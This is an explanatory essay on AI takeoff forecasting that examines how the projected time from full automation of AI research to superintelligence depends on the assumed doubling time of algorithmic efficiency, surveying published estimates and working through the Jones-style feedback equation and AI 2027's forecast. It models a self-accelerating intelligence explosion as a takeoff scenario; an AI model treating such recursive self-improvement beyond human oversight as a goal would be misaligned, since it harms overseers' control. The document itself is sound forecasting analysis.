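# How much projected AI takeoff speed depends on the assumed doubling time of algorithmic efficiency

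## What do takeoff length and efficiency doubling time mean?

An AI takeoff is a period, so far hypothetical, in which AI systems go from matching the researchers who build them to being far better than people at almost everything. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the basic reason to expect one. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat every human at intellectual activities could also design better machines. Researchers have recently turned Good's idea into small mathematical models to estimate how long such a period would last. Modellers have to supply the rate at which AI software is already becoming more efficient, and published measurements of it differ by a factor of ten or more. They also have to supply a number for how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Which of the two matters more depends a good deal on whether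 a modeller picks them separately or calculates the second from the first.

Takeoff length is the projected time from full automation of AI research to superintelligence. Full automation is the point from which AI systems can do all the research work that improves AI software. As a practical test, Ryan Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Redwood Research) counts research as fully automated if removing all but five or ten of the humans would slow progress by less than 5%, after a little time to adapt. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Takeoff length excludes the years before full automation, which forecasters treat separately under the name "timelines".

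Other authors measure takeoff between different points. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value) to AI that could automate all of them. That period ends roughly where takeoff as defined here begins, so two papers that both project a "three-year takeoff" may be referring to different periods.

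### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency rises when better software lets developers reach the same level of AI performance with less compute. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model is about as large as the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and must learn to predict text to a set standard. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the contest's 77 records and found that training time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026. The chips and the target stayed the same, so the 31-fold gain came from software. Some of the gain came from original research, such as a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) that companies later used for large commercial models. Other improvements were routine, such as one contestant's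 switch to a newly released library, which gave a 30% speedup.

A program can also run faster without doing less arithmetic, for instance by keeping the chips busier, but that seems to have mattered little here. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a separate analysis of the same contest, attributes a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole period to such gains, and nearly all the rest to fewer arithmetic operations. The speedrun is still a poor guide to the rate at the frontier. Its models are roughly a thousand times smaller than the largest ones, and METR found that the early records mostly caught up with techniques that other researchers had already published.

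The speedrun measures training efficiency, which depends on the compute needed to build a model. If better software halves that compute, a company can build the same model for half the cost or a more capable one for the same cost. Inference efficiency depends on the compute needed to run a finished model. If that compute halves, the same chips can run twice as many copies. The two kinds of efficiency can improve at different rates. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency brings a twofold to fourfold gain in inference efficiency. This complicates takeoff models because the number of automated researchers a company can run depends most directly on inference efficiency, while the existing estimates of how AI software responds to research effort use training efficiency, as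 Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company's algorithms become twice as efficient, its effective compute doubles, even if it buys no new chips.

### Converting between yearly factors and doubling times

Researchers report growth in algorithmic efficiency as a yearly factor (such as "three times a year"), as log points per year (the natural logarithm of that factor), or as a doubling time. The efficiency doubling time, D, is the time it takes for algorithmic efficiency to double, or equivalently for the compute needed for a fixed performance to halve. In years, D is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the log points per year.

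The speedrun's 31-fold gain over 22 months is 3.43 log points, or 1.87 log points per year. That is a yearly factor of about 6.5 and a doubling time D of about 4.4 months. For language models more broadly, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives a central estimate of 8.4 months.

| Yearly factor | Log points per year | Doublings per year | Doubling time D |
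|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.10 | 1.6 | 7.6 months |
| 6x | 1.79 | 2.6 | 4.6 months |
| 16x | 2.77 | 4.0 | 3.0 months |
| 60x | 4.09 | 5.9 | 2.0 months |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 20 in the first column but by less than 4 in the last. Takeoff models use doublings, so a disagreement that sounds enormous as a yearly factor is much smaller as an input to the model.

### The feedback loop and its equation

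Once AI systems do the research, better software provides more research labour, which in turn improves the software. Chan and colleagues estimate how large the first AI research workforce might be. OpenAI alone can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI models working on research tasks used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researcher-days of work per day, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. Doubling inference efficiency would raise that to 40 million on the same chips.

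If the loop is strong enough, progress speeds up by itself. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of this kind, from software improvements alone and with no growth in compute. To work out whether one happens, most modellers borrow an equation from the economics of innovation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces to work by Charles Jones in 1995:

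dA/dt = c × A^(1 − beta) × E^lambda

Here A is the software level, the single number most takeoff models use to represent the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is research labour. The constant c sets the overall pace. Modellers use the measured doubling time to choose c so that the equation starts at a realistic speed.

Lambda is how much the pace of progress rises when more researchers work in parallel. If lambda is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, Forethought's value, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate work and get in each other's way.

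Beta is how much harder further improvements become as software improves. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate = c × A^(−beta) × E^lambda

With a constant research staff, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−beta), a drop of about 29% when beta is 0.5. Growth slows because researchers find the easy improvements first, and each can be made only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that AI companies have now used up.

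So with a constant number of human researchers, progress always slows down. Full automation changes this because E then grows with A. Suppose that all software progress makes models cheaper to run. Then doubling A doubles the number of automated researchers, and E is proportional to A. If progress instead makes models more capable, the same proportionality needs an extra assumption, namely that the gain in capability is worth a matching number of additional researchers. Chan and colleagues themselves call this potentially questionable, and Tadepalli objects to the general idea that enough mediocre researchers can replace an outstanding one. Most of the literature accepts it anyway, since it makes the mathematics very simple. Writing E = k × A, with k a constant, and substituting gives

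growth rate = constant × A^(lambda − beta)

The growth rate now rises with A only if lambda is greater than beta, which means that the returns to research, r = lambda/beta, must exceed 1. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if r is below 1, it slows.

More intuitively, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If r is 1.2, doubling the research input produces 1.2 doublings of software efficiency and therefore 1.2 doublings of the workforce, which is more than the next round requires. If r is 0.8, the workforce ends each round a little short of what the next one requires.

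The equation also implies that each doubling takes 2^(beta − lambda) times as long as the one before, so even small differences in length compound. If lambda is 0.6, for illustration, a beta of 0.5 gives an r of 1.2, and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. A beta of 0.75 gives an r of 0.8, and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last.

Notation varies between papers. Ord uses r for 1 + lambda − beta. His threshold for acceleration is also 1, but his values differ away from the threshold. For example, a lambda of 0.6 and a beta of 0.5 make his r 1.1, not 1.2. Forethought adds compute for experiments as a second research input alongside labour, which reduces the effect of labour. Its formulas therefore replace lambda with lambda multiplied by labour's share, which Forethought assumes is one half.

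On the day AI systems take over all the research, the amount of research labour jumps, and software progress speeds up by a factor of f, the initial speed-up. The first doubling after full automation therefore takes D divided by f. Forethought's middle assumptions are a D of 3 months and an f of 8, so the first doubling takes about 11 days.

### How far away is superintelligence?

A takeoff length needs an endpoint, and the equation does not contain one. If r stays above 1, A goes to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen, and takes it as a sign that the equation must stop applying before then. Some forecasters use a milestone as the endpoint. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, for example, estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one capability level to the next, then divides by an AI speed-up. This keeps the definition close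 to what people care about but requires several more judgement calls.

The worked examples here instead use a fixed distance, a million-fold gain in software efficiency, which is about 20 doublings. They use a million because Greenblatt has tried to estimate what a gain of that size would do. In his Redwood Research post, he guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute could bring three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and better quality. A million-fold gain is six tenfold increases, which would give roughly 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking about four times faster. He imagines starting with 20,000 AI researchers at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human in the field. The gain would turn them into 20 million at 200 times human speed, with ability well beyond the human range. Davidson and Houlden interpret the gain the same way but start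 from slightly different numbers, and end up with 30 million superintelligent researchers at 120 times human speed.

Greenblatt warns that all this is more speculative than his usual writing, with "huge error bars" on the quality estimate. The choice of 20 doublings is a convention, and no evidence favors that number over others. It does at least look reachable, since 20 doublings is about a million-fold gain. Forethought guesses that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation before it hits its limits, which puts 20 doublings at the bottom of that range.

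The effect of the chosen endpoint on takeoff length depends on r. If r is 1, progress is steady, and half as many doublings take half the time. If r is above 1, progress accelerates, so the last doublings are quick and moving the endpoint changes the length little. If r is below 1, the last doublings are the slowest, so moving the endpoint changes the length a lot.

The distance and D must also count doublings of the same quantity. Greenblatt uses effective compute. Forethought measures software in equivalents of parallel researchers and estimates that one doubling of training efficiency equals about two doublings in that unit, so a 6-month doubling time becomes 3 months in its model. Greenblatt's million-fold gain would be about 40 doublings in Forethought's unit. The worked examples use algorithmic efficiency for both D and the 20 doublings.

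### Two kinds of sensitivity test

A one-at-a-time test changes one input and holds the others fixed, as Forethought did when they ran their simulation with initial speed-ups of 2, 8 and 32. A variance-based test repeatedly draws all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges and estimates how much the variance in the results would fall, on average, if one input were known exactly. That reduction, as a share of the total variance, is the first-order Sobol index, which *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) defines formally. According to *sensobol* (2021), these shares usually add up to less than one, because inputs interact. For instance, adding a month to the doubling time lengthens a takeoff more when returns to research are poor than when they are good.

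## How far apart are the measured efficiency rates?

Either kind of test needs a range for each input, and almost any input looks important if its range is wide enough. For the efficiency doubling time D, most central estimates for language models run from 2 months to a little over 8. They differ partly because teams define equal performance differently. One team may hold fixed how well a model predicts text, and another the length of the programming tasks it can finish. Another problem is that all the estimates come from years when compute grew quickly, whereas many takeoff models hold compute constant.

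### Compute needed to predict text

*Algorithmic progress in language models* covers the longest period, 2012 to 2023. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to predict the next word equally well has fallen, using results for 231 models on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two standard collections of text. Few old and new models perform equally well, so the team could not simply compare pairs. They instead fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data, and estimated the rate of progress from added terms that make each parameter and each word of data more effective every year. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best of about 90 versions gives 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

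The intervals are wide partly because developers bought more compute at the same time as they adopted better algorithms, which makes the two effects hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an argument by Parker Whitfill of MIT that correcting for this could shrink the estimated gain between 2014 and 2023, originally 22,000-fold, by a factor of about ten. Over nine years, that would lengthen D only from about 7.5 months to 9.7.

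Other gaps in the data suggest that a doubling time of 8.4 months is too long for today's models. The data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out fine-tuning and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to using up to ten times more pre-training compute, although such models cost a lot more to run.

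### Capability scores and task lengths

Newer studies hold model capability fixed. But models master most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) within a year or two, so no single benchmark covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fitting one scale to 38 benchmarks and 179 models. Each model has a capability score and each benchmark has a difficulty score. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get about half the questions right.

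The team then splits capability into a part due to compute and a part due to algorithms:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from families of models that a developer trained with the same recipe at several sizes. Subtracting the effect of compute from each model's score then gives b. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing that by k (0.168) gives 1.77 log points a year, which is a yearly factor of about 6 and a doubling time D of 4.7 months.

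The uncertainty is very large, since k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, of four models each. The first two families give 5x and 4x a year. Llama 3.1 gives 20x, or a D of 2.8 months, because extra compute seems to have helped those models less, so more of the historical improvement is attributed to algorithms. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result than of the others, but found no strong reason to drop it. Across the three families, the range is 1x to 50x a year, or from no progress to a doubling every 2.1 months.

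The estimate also depends on which models count as the frontier. If the team follows the models with the best algorithms at each date, whatever their size, the central estimate rises to 9x a year (3x to 40x), a D of 3.8 months. This version is arguably the relevant one, because a takeoff model is supposed to describe the best software available. But b is noisy, so the highest values at any date will tend to include some that are too high by chance.

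Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes half the time. They look at how the horizon lengthens with training compute inside two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stay the same. A 1% increase in compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%. They can then ask how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the horizons that METR measured:

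algorithmic progress = (growth of time horizon / 0.454) − growth of training compute

Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 1.19 log points a year. That trend implies that effective compute grew by about 2.6 log points a year. Physical compute accounts for roughly half of this growth and algorithmic progress for the rest. Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at 1.265 log points a year (95% interval 0.667 to 3.614), which is a doubling time of 6.6 months (2.3 to 12.5). Unlike the text-prediction estimate, theirs includes improvements made after pre-training.

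Algorithmic progress is estimated here by subtracting one large number from another, which magnifies errors. If the true response to compute were 10% weaker, at about 0.41, the estimate would rise by nearly a quarter. The response may be weaker, since the gains from compute flatten a little among the largest models. The team suspects this is because Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same amount of text, so the larger models got less data than they could have used. Adjusting for this improves the fit but does not entirely remove the flattening. This study and the benchmark study both rely on Llama 3.1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

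Progress on both measures has sped up, and an average over several years hides this. Tadepalli uses a time-horizon trend of 1.93 log points a year since 2023. Using that instead of the longer trend in the formula above, with training compute growing 4.5x a year, gives algorithmic progress of about 2.7 log points a year and a D of three months. The benchmark study found that frontier capability scores rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. With k unchanged, the same calculation gives a D of a little over three months.

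These figures are rough and probably overstate how fast efficiency improved. Some of the acceleration came from running models for longer on each question, and the calculation would count that gain as better algorithms. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that roughly half of the measured progress on one science benchmark coincided with higher spending per question.

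### The price of a fixed score

That price study also estimates efficiency, but for inference, not training. It multiplied archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the cost of reaching a given score. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per question.

Prices also fall when companies accept lower profits or buy better chips. Gundlach and colleagues reduce the effect of profits by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They account for better chips by dividing the yearly price decline by the yearly improvement in hardware. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the remaining gain is 3.22x a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75), which corresponds to a D of 7.1 months (4.4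 to 19.3). The central estimate on a benchmark of competition mathematics is almost the same, at 3.28x.

The hardware adjustment looks slightly too large. The team assumes that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, so it divides by 1.43. But in the source it cites, performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, which would mean dividing by 1.3. The gain would then be about 3.5x a year and D about 6.6 months, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

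The choice of models matters far more. The 3.22x comes from 35 price points for models that were cheaper or better than everything before them. With all 72 open-weight price points, the estimate drops to 0.85x a year (0.43 to 1.70), which would mean software was getting less efficient. The team replies that many developers were aiming at other things, such as speed. That seems right, and a takeoff model should follow the best software rather than the average. However, a sample limited to models that improved on earlier ones will tend to show improvement.

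The rate also depends on how good the model has to be. For models of all kinds, and without adjusting for hardware, the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 31x a year in the top score band and 1.7x a year in the lowest. A single D averages over this difference, although an automated AI researcher would presumably belong near the top.

Doubling times for inference and training are not obviously comparable. Forethought estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency brings a twofold to fourfold gain in inference efficiency. On that estimate, an inference doubling time of 7.1 months would correspond to a training doubling time of about 3.6 to 7.1 months, so the price study agrees only loosely with the training studies.

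Much larger numbers appear in discussions of AI prices. Tadepalli quotes an Epoch AI analysis in which the price of a fixed capability fell by 9x to 900x a year. A 900x drop would imply a doubling about every five weeks if it were all due to efficiency, but these figures also include cheaper hardware, thinner profit margins and distillation. In distillation, a developer spends extra training compute on a large model and then uses it to teach a small one that is cheap to run.

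### The claim of 16x to 60x a year

The fastest estimate of progress in algorithmic efficiency itself is from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The team estimates that efficiency improves 16x to 60x a year, which is a doubling time (D) of 2 to 3 months.

Critics object that a few compute-heavy models drive the result. If the first model to reach some level of capability used ten times more compute than the algorithms of its day required, and a competitor reached the same level a year later with a sixtieth of the compute, the measured gain would be 60-fold. But a factor of ten would come from waste in the first model, and only a factor of six from better algorithms, so D would be 4.6 months rather than 2. The first model to reach a new level is often very large, so this is a serious problem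 for any method that compares later models with the first.

A very short D is still possible despite the objection. The Llama 3.1 version of the benchmark estimate, which separates compute from algorithms in a different way, has a 95% interval of 7x to 50x a year. The fast end of the time-horizon interval, 2.3 months, is also close to MIRI's figure. But both estimates depend on Llama 3.1, and neither has a central value near 60x a year. Two months is best read as the shortest doubling time that current evidence doesn't rule out.

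### How much would survive if compute stopped growing?

All of these rates come from a period when AI companies were training on several times more compute each year, whereas many takeoff models project what happens if compute stays fixed. This difference wouldn't matter if every improvement saved the same percentage of compute for a small model as for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether that was true by retraining old and new designs.

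They started with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one modern component at a time, such as the optimizer or the method for tracking word order, with an older one. Most swaps changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted 21.7-fold efficiency gain for the modern transformer over an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

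Next, they trained LSTMs and transformers at a series of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times more compute than the transformer to reach a fairly easy error target, and 29 times more to reach a harder one. The gap between a modern transformer and one with components from around 2017 did not grow with scale, which suggests that most of the smaller improvements since then help about equally at any scale.

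The team extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, the 2023 level of the trend in training compute among notable models (the trend among the best-performing models is steeper). They also added estimates from the literature for improvements they had not tested. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributes 352x. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, contributes 3.7x and also matters more for larger models. All other improvements contribute 2.6x. Together, these multiply to about 3,360x between 2012 and 2023, and 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, depends on compute. The average gain is 2.1x a year, or a D of about 11 months.

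This is a long extrapolation, since the fitted curves begin at 10^16 operations and the 2023 level is more than a million times higher. Researchers have published little about how best to train larger LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might fall behind more slowly. The team also ran no experiments on training data and studied nothing after 2023. But most of the gain still depends on scale if the gap between the two slopes is 25% larger or smaller.

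Gundlach and colleagues also show that growing compute can look like algorithmic progress. Suppose a company trains a larger model every year with the same modern design. Compared with LSTMs of the same performance, its models become about 63% more efficient each year, a D of 17 months, because LSTMs fall further behind as performance rises. Compared with a plain transformer, its models stay 2x more efficient, so the measured progress is zero. The company has not improved any algorithm, and the progress measured against LSTMs would stop if its compute stopped growing.

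For one of his estimates, Tadepalli takes the strict view of these results and counts only the 2.6x gain that is independent of scale. He quotes a total of 6,930x from the same study, but the scale-independent part is 2.6x either way. A 2.6x gain over 11 years is about 0.09 log points a year, which gives a doubling time of nearly eight years.

Eight years is too long a doubling time to use as an input, because it leaves out scale-dependent improvements, which can yield large gains even at a fixed amount of compute. A company whose compute had always been at the 2023 level would still have gained 352x by switching from LSTMs to transformers, and would have missed only the extra gain from applying transformers at ever larger scales. The size of the gain depends on the level at which compute is fixed. At the 2023 level, the improvements in the study multiply efficiency by the full 3,360x, so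 D is about 11 months. At 10^16 operations, they may multiply it by only 20x, for a D of about two and a half years. Takeoff models hold compute above the 2023 level, so 11 months is the better guide.

That assumption is still not safe. A single invention accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and no one knows when another of that size will come. Researchers may also need growing compute to recognise such an invention, since it can look unimpressive in small tests. On the other hand, *Algorithmic progress in language models* notes that some tricks lose their value as models grow, so certain gains that would be lost as compute grows would last if it stayed fixed.

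Forethought estimates that holding compute fixed would lengthen the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13. This would lower the growth rate from 1.19 to 0.64 log points a year, a little over half the original rate. Whitfill and colleagues make a more pessimistic assumption, that compute for experiments is the only input to research. In that case, progress with fixed compute would gradually fade away.

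### A working range of 2 to 13 months

The worked examples vary D from 2 to 13 months, or from 64x to 1.9x per year. Two months is the fast end of MIRI's estimate and is close to the fast ends of the benchmark and time-horizon intervals. Thirteen months is Forethought's figure for fixed compute. It is slightly longer than the 11 months from the retraining study and the 12.5 months at the slow end of the time-horizon interval, and slightly shorter than the 14.3 months at the slow end of the text-prediction interval.

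Between these extremes, the examples use doubling times of 4.5 and 8 months. The 4.5-month figure is close to the benchmark estimate of 4.7 months and the NanoGPT speedrun's 4.4 months. The 8-month figure is close to the older text-prediction estimate, and the price and time-horizon studies are fairly close to it, at 7.1 and 6.6 months.

The range covers the values that seem worth running through the model. It is not a confidence interval, and its parts are not equally likely. Recent progress suggests that the faster half, perhaps 3 to 5 months, better describes what AI companies have achieved with growing compute. For a takeoff with fixed compute, the slower half seems more plausible, and 2 months is hard to defend without assuming that almost none of the measured progress depended on scale. Better evidence may be slow to arrive. Tadepalli's October 2026 paper uses only efficiency rates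 from 2025 or earlier, which it combines into a weighted average equivalent to a D of about 9 months.

Several published values fall outside the range. The eight-year figure is slower because it excludes most of the gains that a company with a lot of compute would get. Raw price declines are faster because much of what they measure is not software. The estimates of zero or negative progress, from the edge of the benchmark study and from the full set of open-weight models, are harder to dismiss on statistical grounds. But they fit poorly with the other measurements, and a takeoff model could make little use of them because it needs a positive starting rate. In computer vision, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 9 months, which is well inside the range, though the estimate's interval extends to 25 months.

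| Estimate | Held fixed | Models and years | Log points per year | D in months (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Capability level | Recent language models | 2.77 to 4.09 | 3.0 to 2.0 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Prediction error and hardware | One small model, 2024–2026 | 1.87 | 4.4 |
| Ho and colleagues | Score across 38 benchmarks | Frontier models to 2025 | 1.77 | 4.7 (2.1 to no progress) |
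| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizon | Non-Chinese models, 2019–2025 | 1.27 | 6.6 (2.3 to 12.5) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | GPQA Diamond score | Best open-weight models, 2024–2025 | 1.17 | 7.1 (4.4 to 19.3; 90%) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text-prediction error | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, retraining | Text-prediction error, at 2023 compute | LSTMs and transformers, 2012–2023 | 0.74 | 11 |
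| Forethought | Performance, with compute no longer growing | Calculation from a 7-month D | 0.64 | 13 |
| Tadepalli, scale-independent gains only | Text-prediction error | As in the retraining study | 0.09 | About 92 |

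## What happens if only the doubling time changes?

If the doubling time D rises from 2 months to 13 months, the two ends of the working range, and nothing else in the basic takeoff equation changes, takeoff takes 6.5 times as long. This assumes that superintelligence is a fixed number of efficiency doublings away. Some well-known forecasts measure the distance in years of work instead, which can remove most of D's influence.

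### Why takeoff length is proportional to D

Let q be the length of each software doubling relative to the one before:

q = 2^−(lambda − beta)

If the first doubling takes D, the second takes D × q, the third takes D × q², and so on. N doublings therefore take

T = D × (1 + q + q² + … + q^(N−1))

This is a geometric series, which simplifies to

T = D × (1 − q^N) / (1 − q)

When lambda equals beta, q is 1 and the fraction is undefined, but every doubling takes D, so T = N × D.

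T is D times a multiplier that depends only on lambda, beta and N, so doubling D doubles T, whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Lambda and beta affect how many months a longer D adds to takeoff. Each extra month of D lengthens a 20-doubling takeoff by 20 months if r is 1, but by only about four months with the strong acceleration that Chan and colleagues assume.

The same result holds for other equations. Ord writes the time to reach any software level as the integral of 1/f(A), where f(A) is the speed of progress at level A. If progress is half as fast at every level, 1/f(A) is twice as large at every level, so the total time doubles. A modeller could add a ceiling on software quality, or let the returns to research worsen as software improves, and T would still scale with D. Forethought's simulation has both features, and starting it at twice the speed makes the whole explosion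 happen twice as fast.

Proportionality fails if some step takes a fixed time regardless of D, as a training run might. It also fails if the modeller calculates lambda and beta from the same efficiency data as D.

### A tenfold pace after 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the equation to project how long it would take after full automation for AI progress to become ten times faster than today. They set lambda to 1.40 and beta to 1.01, the averages of central estimates for three subfields of AI research, which makes r about 1.39. The lambda is surprisingly high, since a value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress.

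The difference between lambda and beta is 0.39. Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software has to double log2(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. The team rounds this up to nine to keep the sum simple. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, based on the benchmark study of training efficiency. Then

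T = 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The projection assumes that when AI systems take over the research, progress initially continues at today's pace. This is cautious, given how large the team expects the first AI workforce to be. An eightfold initial speed-up would shorten the 17 months to about two.

The figure is also slightly too long, because progress accelerates during each doubling as well as between doublings. If efficiency is doubling every 4.5 months on the day of full automation, and acceleration begins that day, the first doubling takes about 3.9 months. Progress then reaches the tenfold pace after about 15 months. This correction shortens every projection by the same 12%, so it doesn't affect comparisons between values of D.

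Chan and colleagues leave out compute and data bottlenecks, and they warn that economists have tested equations of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year. A 4.5-month doubling time means growth of more than 500% a year before any acceleration. The projection is best read as what the historical estimates would imply if nothing else slowed progress.

### The same projection at four doubling times

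Changing D while keeping lambda at 1.40 and beta at 1.01 gives the following results, using the unrounded value of q.

| Doubling time D | Nine doublings (pace at least ten times faster) | 20 doublings (million-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7.7 months | 8.4 months |
| 4.5 months | 17.3 months | 18.9 months |
| 8 months | 30.8 months | 33.6 months |
| 13 months | 50.1 months | 54.6 months |

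Superintelligence arrives after about eight months with the shortest doubling time and after four and a half years with the longest. In each column, the largest value is 6.5 times the smallest, the same ratio as between the longest and shortest doubling times.

The first few doublings take up most of the time. With a D of 4.5 months, the first four take about 12.5 of the 19 months, and the last 11 take less than two. Takeoff length therefore depends mainly on progress shortly after full automation, when the doubling time is still close to D. The end of the calculation is much less believable. The twentieth doubling takes about 19 hours, and even an infinite number of doublings would finish in 19.0 months. However, these late doublings account for little of the total. If the last ten each took ten times as long as projected, takeoff would last about 30 months instead of 19, a smaller change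 than moving D from 4.5 months to 8.

The 4.5-month doubling time is more doubtful than the arithmetic, because it comes from a period when compute was growing, while the model holds compute fixed. Chan and colleagues point out that growing compute could have inflated estimates of r, but they do not correct D for this. If fixed compute slowed progress by the factor Forethought estimates, the doubling time would be about 8.4 months, and the 20-doubling takeoff would last about 35 months instead of 19.

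### Measuring the distance in years of human work

AI 2027's April 2025 takeoff forecast, by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, does not use an efficiency doubling time as an input. For each stage on the path to superintelligence, it takes the number of years that a fixed number of human researchers would need on fixed hardware and divides it by the speed-up from AI.

Two of the stages come after full automation. The first starts with an AI that matches the best human researcher but is faster and cheap enough to run in large numbers, and ends with one that is vastly better than any human at AI research. The second runs from there to superintelligence.

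| Stage | Human-only time (median) | Speed-up at start and end | Projected time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25x to 250x | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250x to 2,000x | 0.16 years |

The 19 years come from a calculation about cumulative research effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that matching a median researcher at the leading company takes about 10 years of research at 2025 levels of effort, and that matching the best one takes another 5. That second step multiplies cumulative effort by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. They define the next step as twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so it multiplies cumulative effort by 1.5 squared, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years. They get the 95 years from a similar calculation with a larger jump.

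The speed-up rises exponentially within each stage. If it goes from 25x to 250x over the first stage's 19 years of human work, the average speed-up is about 64x, so the stage takes 19 divided by 64, or 0.3 years. The same method gives 0.16 years for the second stage. With these central values, 114 years of human work takes about five and a half months. The forecast's median start and end dates, July 2027 and April 2028, are further apart because the full simulation also includes cases in which the human-only times are very long.

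The doubling time, D, cancels because a longer D means fewer doublings to superintelligence but proportionally more time for each. Suppose that superintelligence is 10 years of progress away at the human pace, and that AI makes progress 25 times faster throughout. If D is 2 months, superintelligence is 60 doublings away, and each takes 0.08 months with AI. If D is 13 months, it is about 9.2 doublings away, and each takes 0.52 months. Takeoff lasts 4.8 months in both cases.

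Kokotajlo and Lifland get this result because they measure the distance in years and also attach each speed-up to a milestone, so AI reaches a 250x speed-up after the same number of human-equivalent years whatever D is. In the equation that Chan and colleagues use, acceleration depends on the number of doublings, so D usually matters even when the distance is measured in years. If superintelligence is 10 human-pace years away in that model, takeoff takes about 8 months with a D of 2 months and 50 months with a D of 13 months. The range is sixfold because a shorter D fits more doublings, and therefore more acceleration, into each year of progress. D cancels in that model only when lambda equals beta.

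A modeller who holds the years fixed is also making a strong claim about how much software must improve to reach superintelligence. In the 10-year example, software becomes about 600 times more efficient if D is 13 months, but more than 10^18 times more efficient if D is 2 months. The second gain is larger than Forethought's highest guess for how far software could improve after full automation. If the capability gap is the same in both cases, a modeller who learns that D is 2 months should reduce the 10-year estimate.

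AI 2027's human-only times probably depend on algorithmic efficiency, even though the simulation doesn't model this dependence explicitly. In one scenario behind those times, the next milestone needs more training compute than a company has, so researchers must first make training more efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would take humans about five years. A faster efficiency trend should presumably lower that guess.

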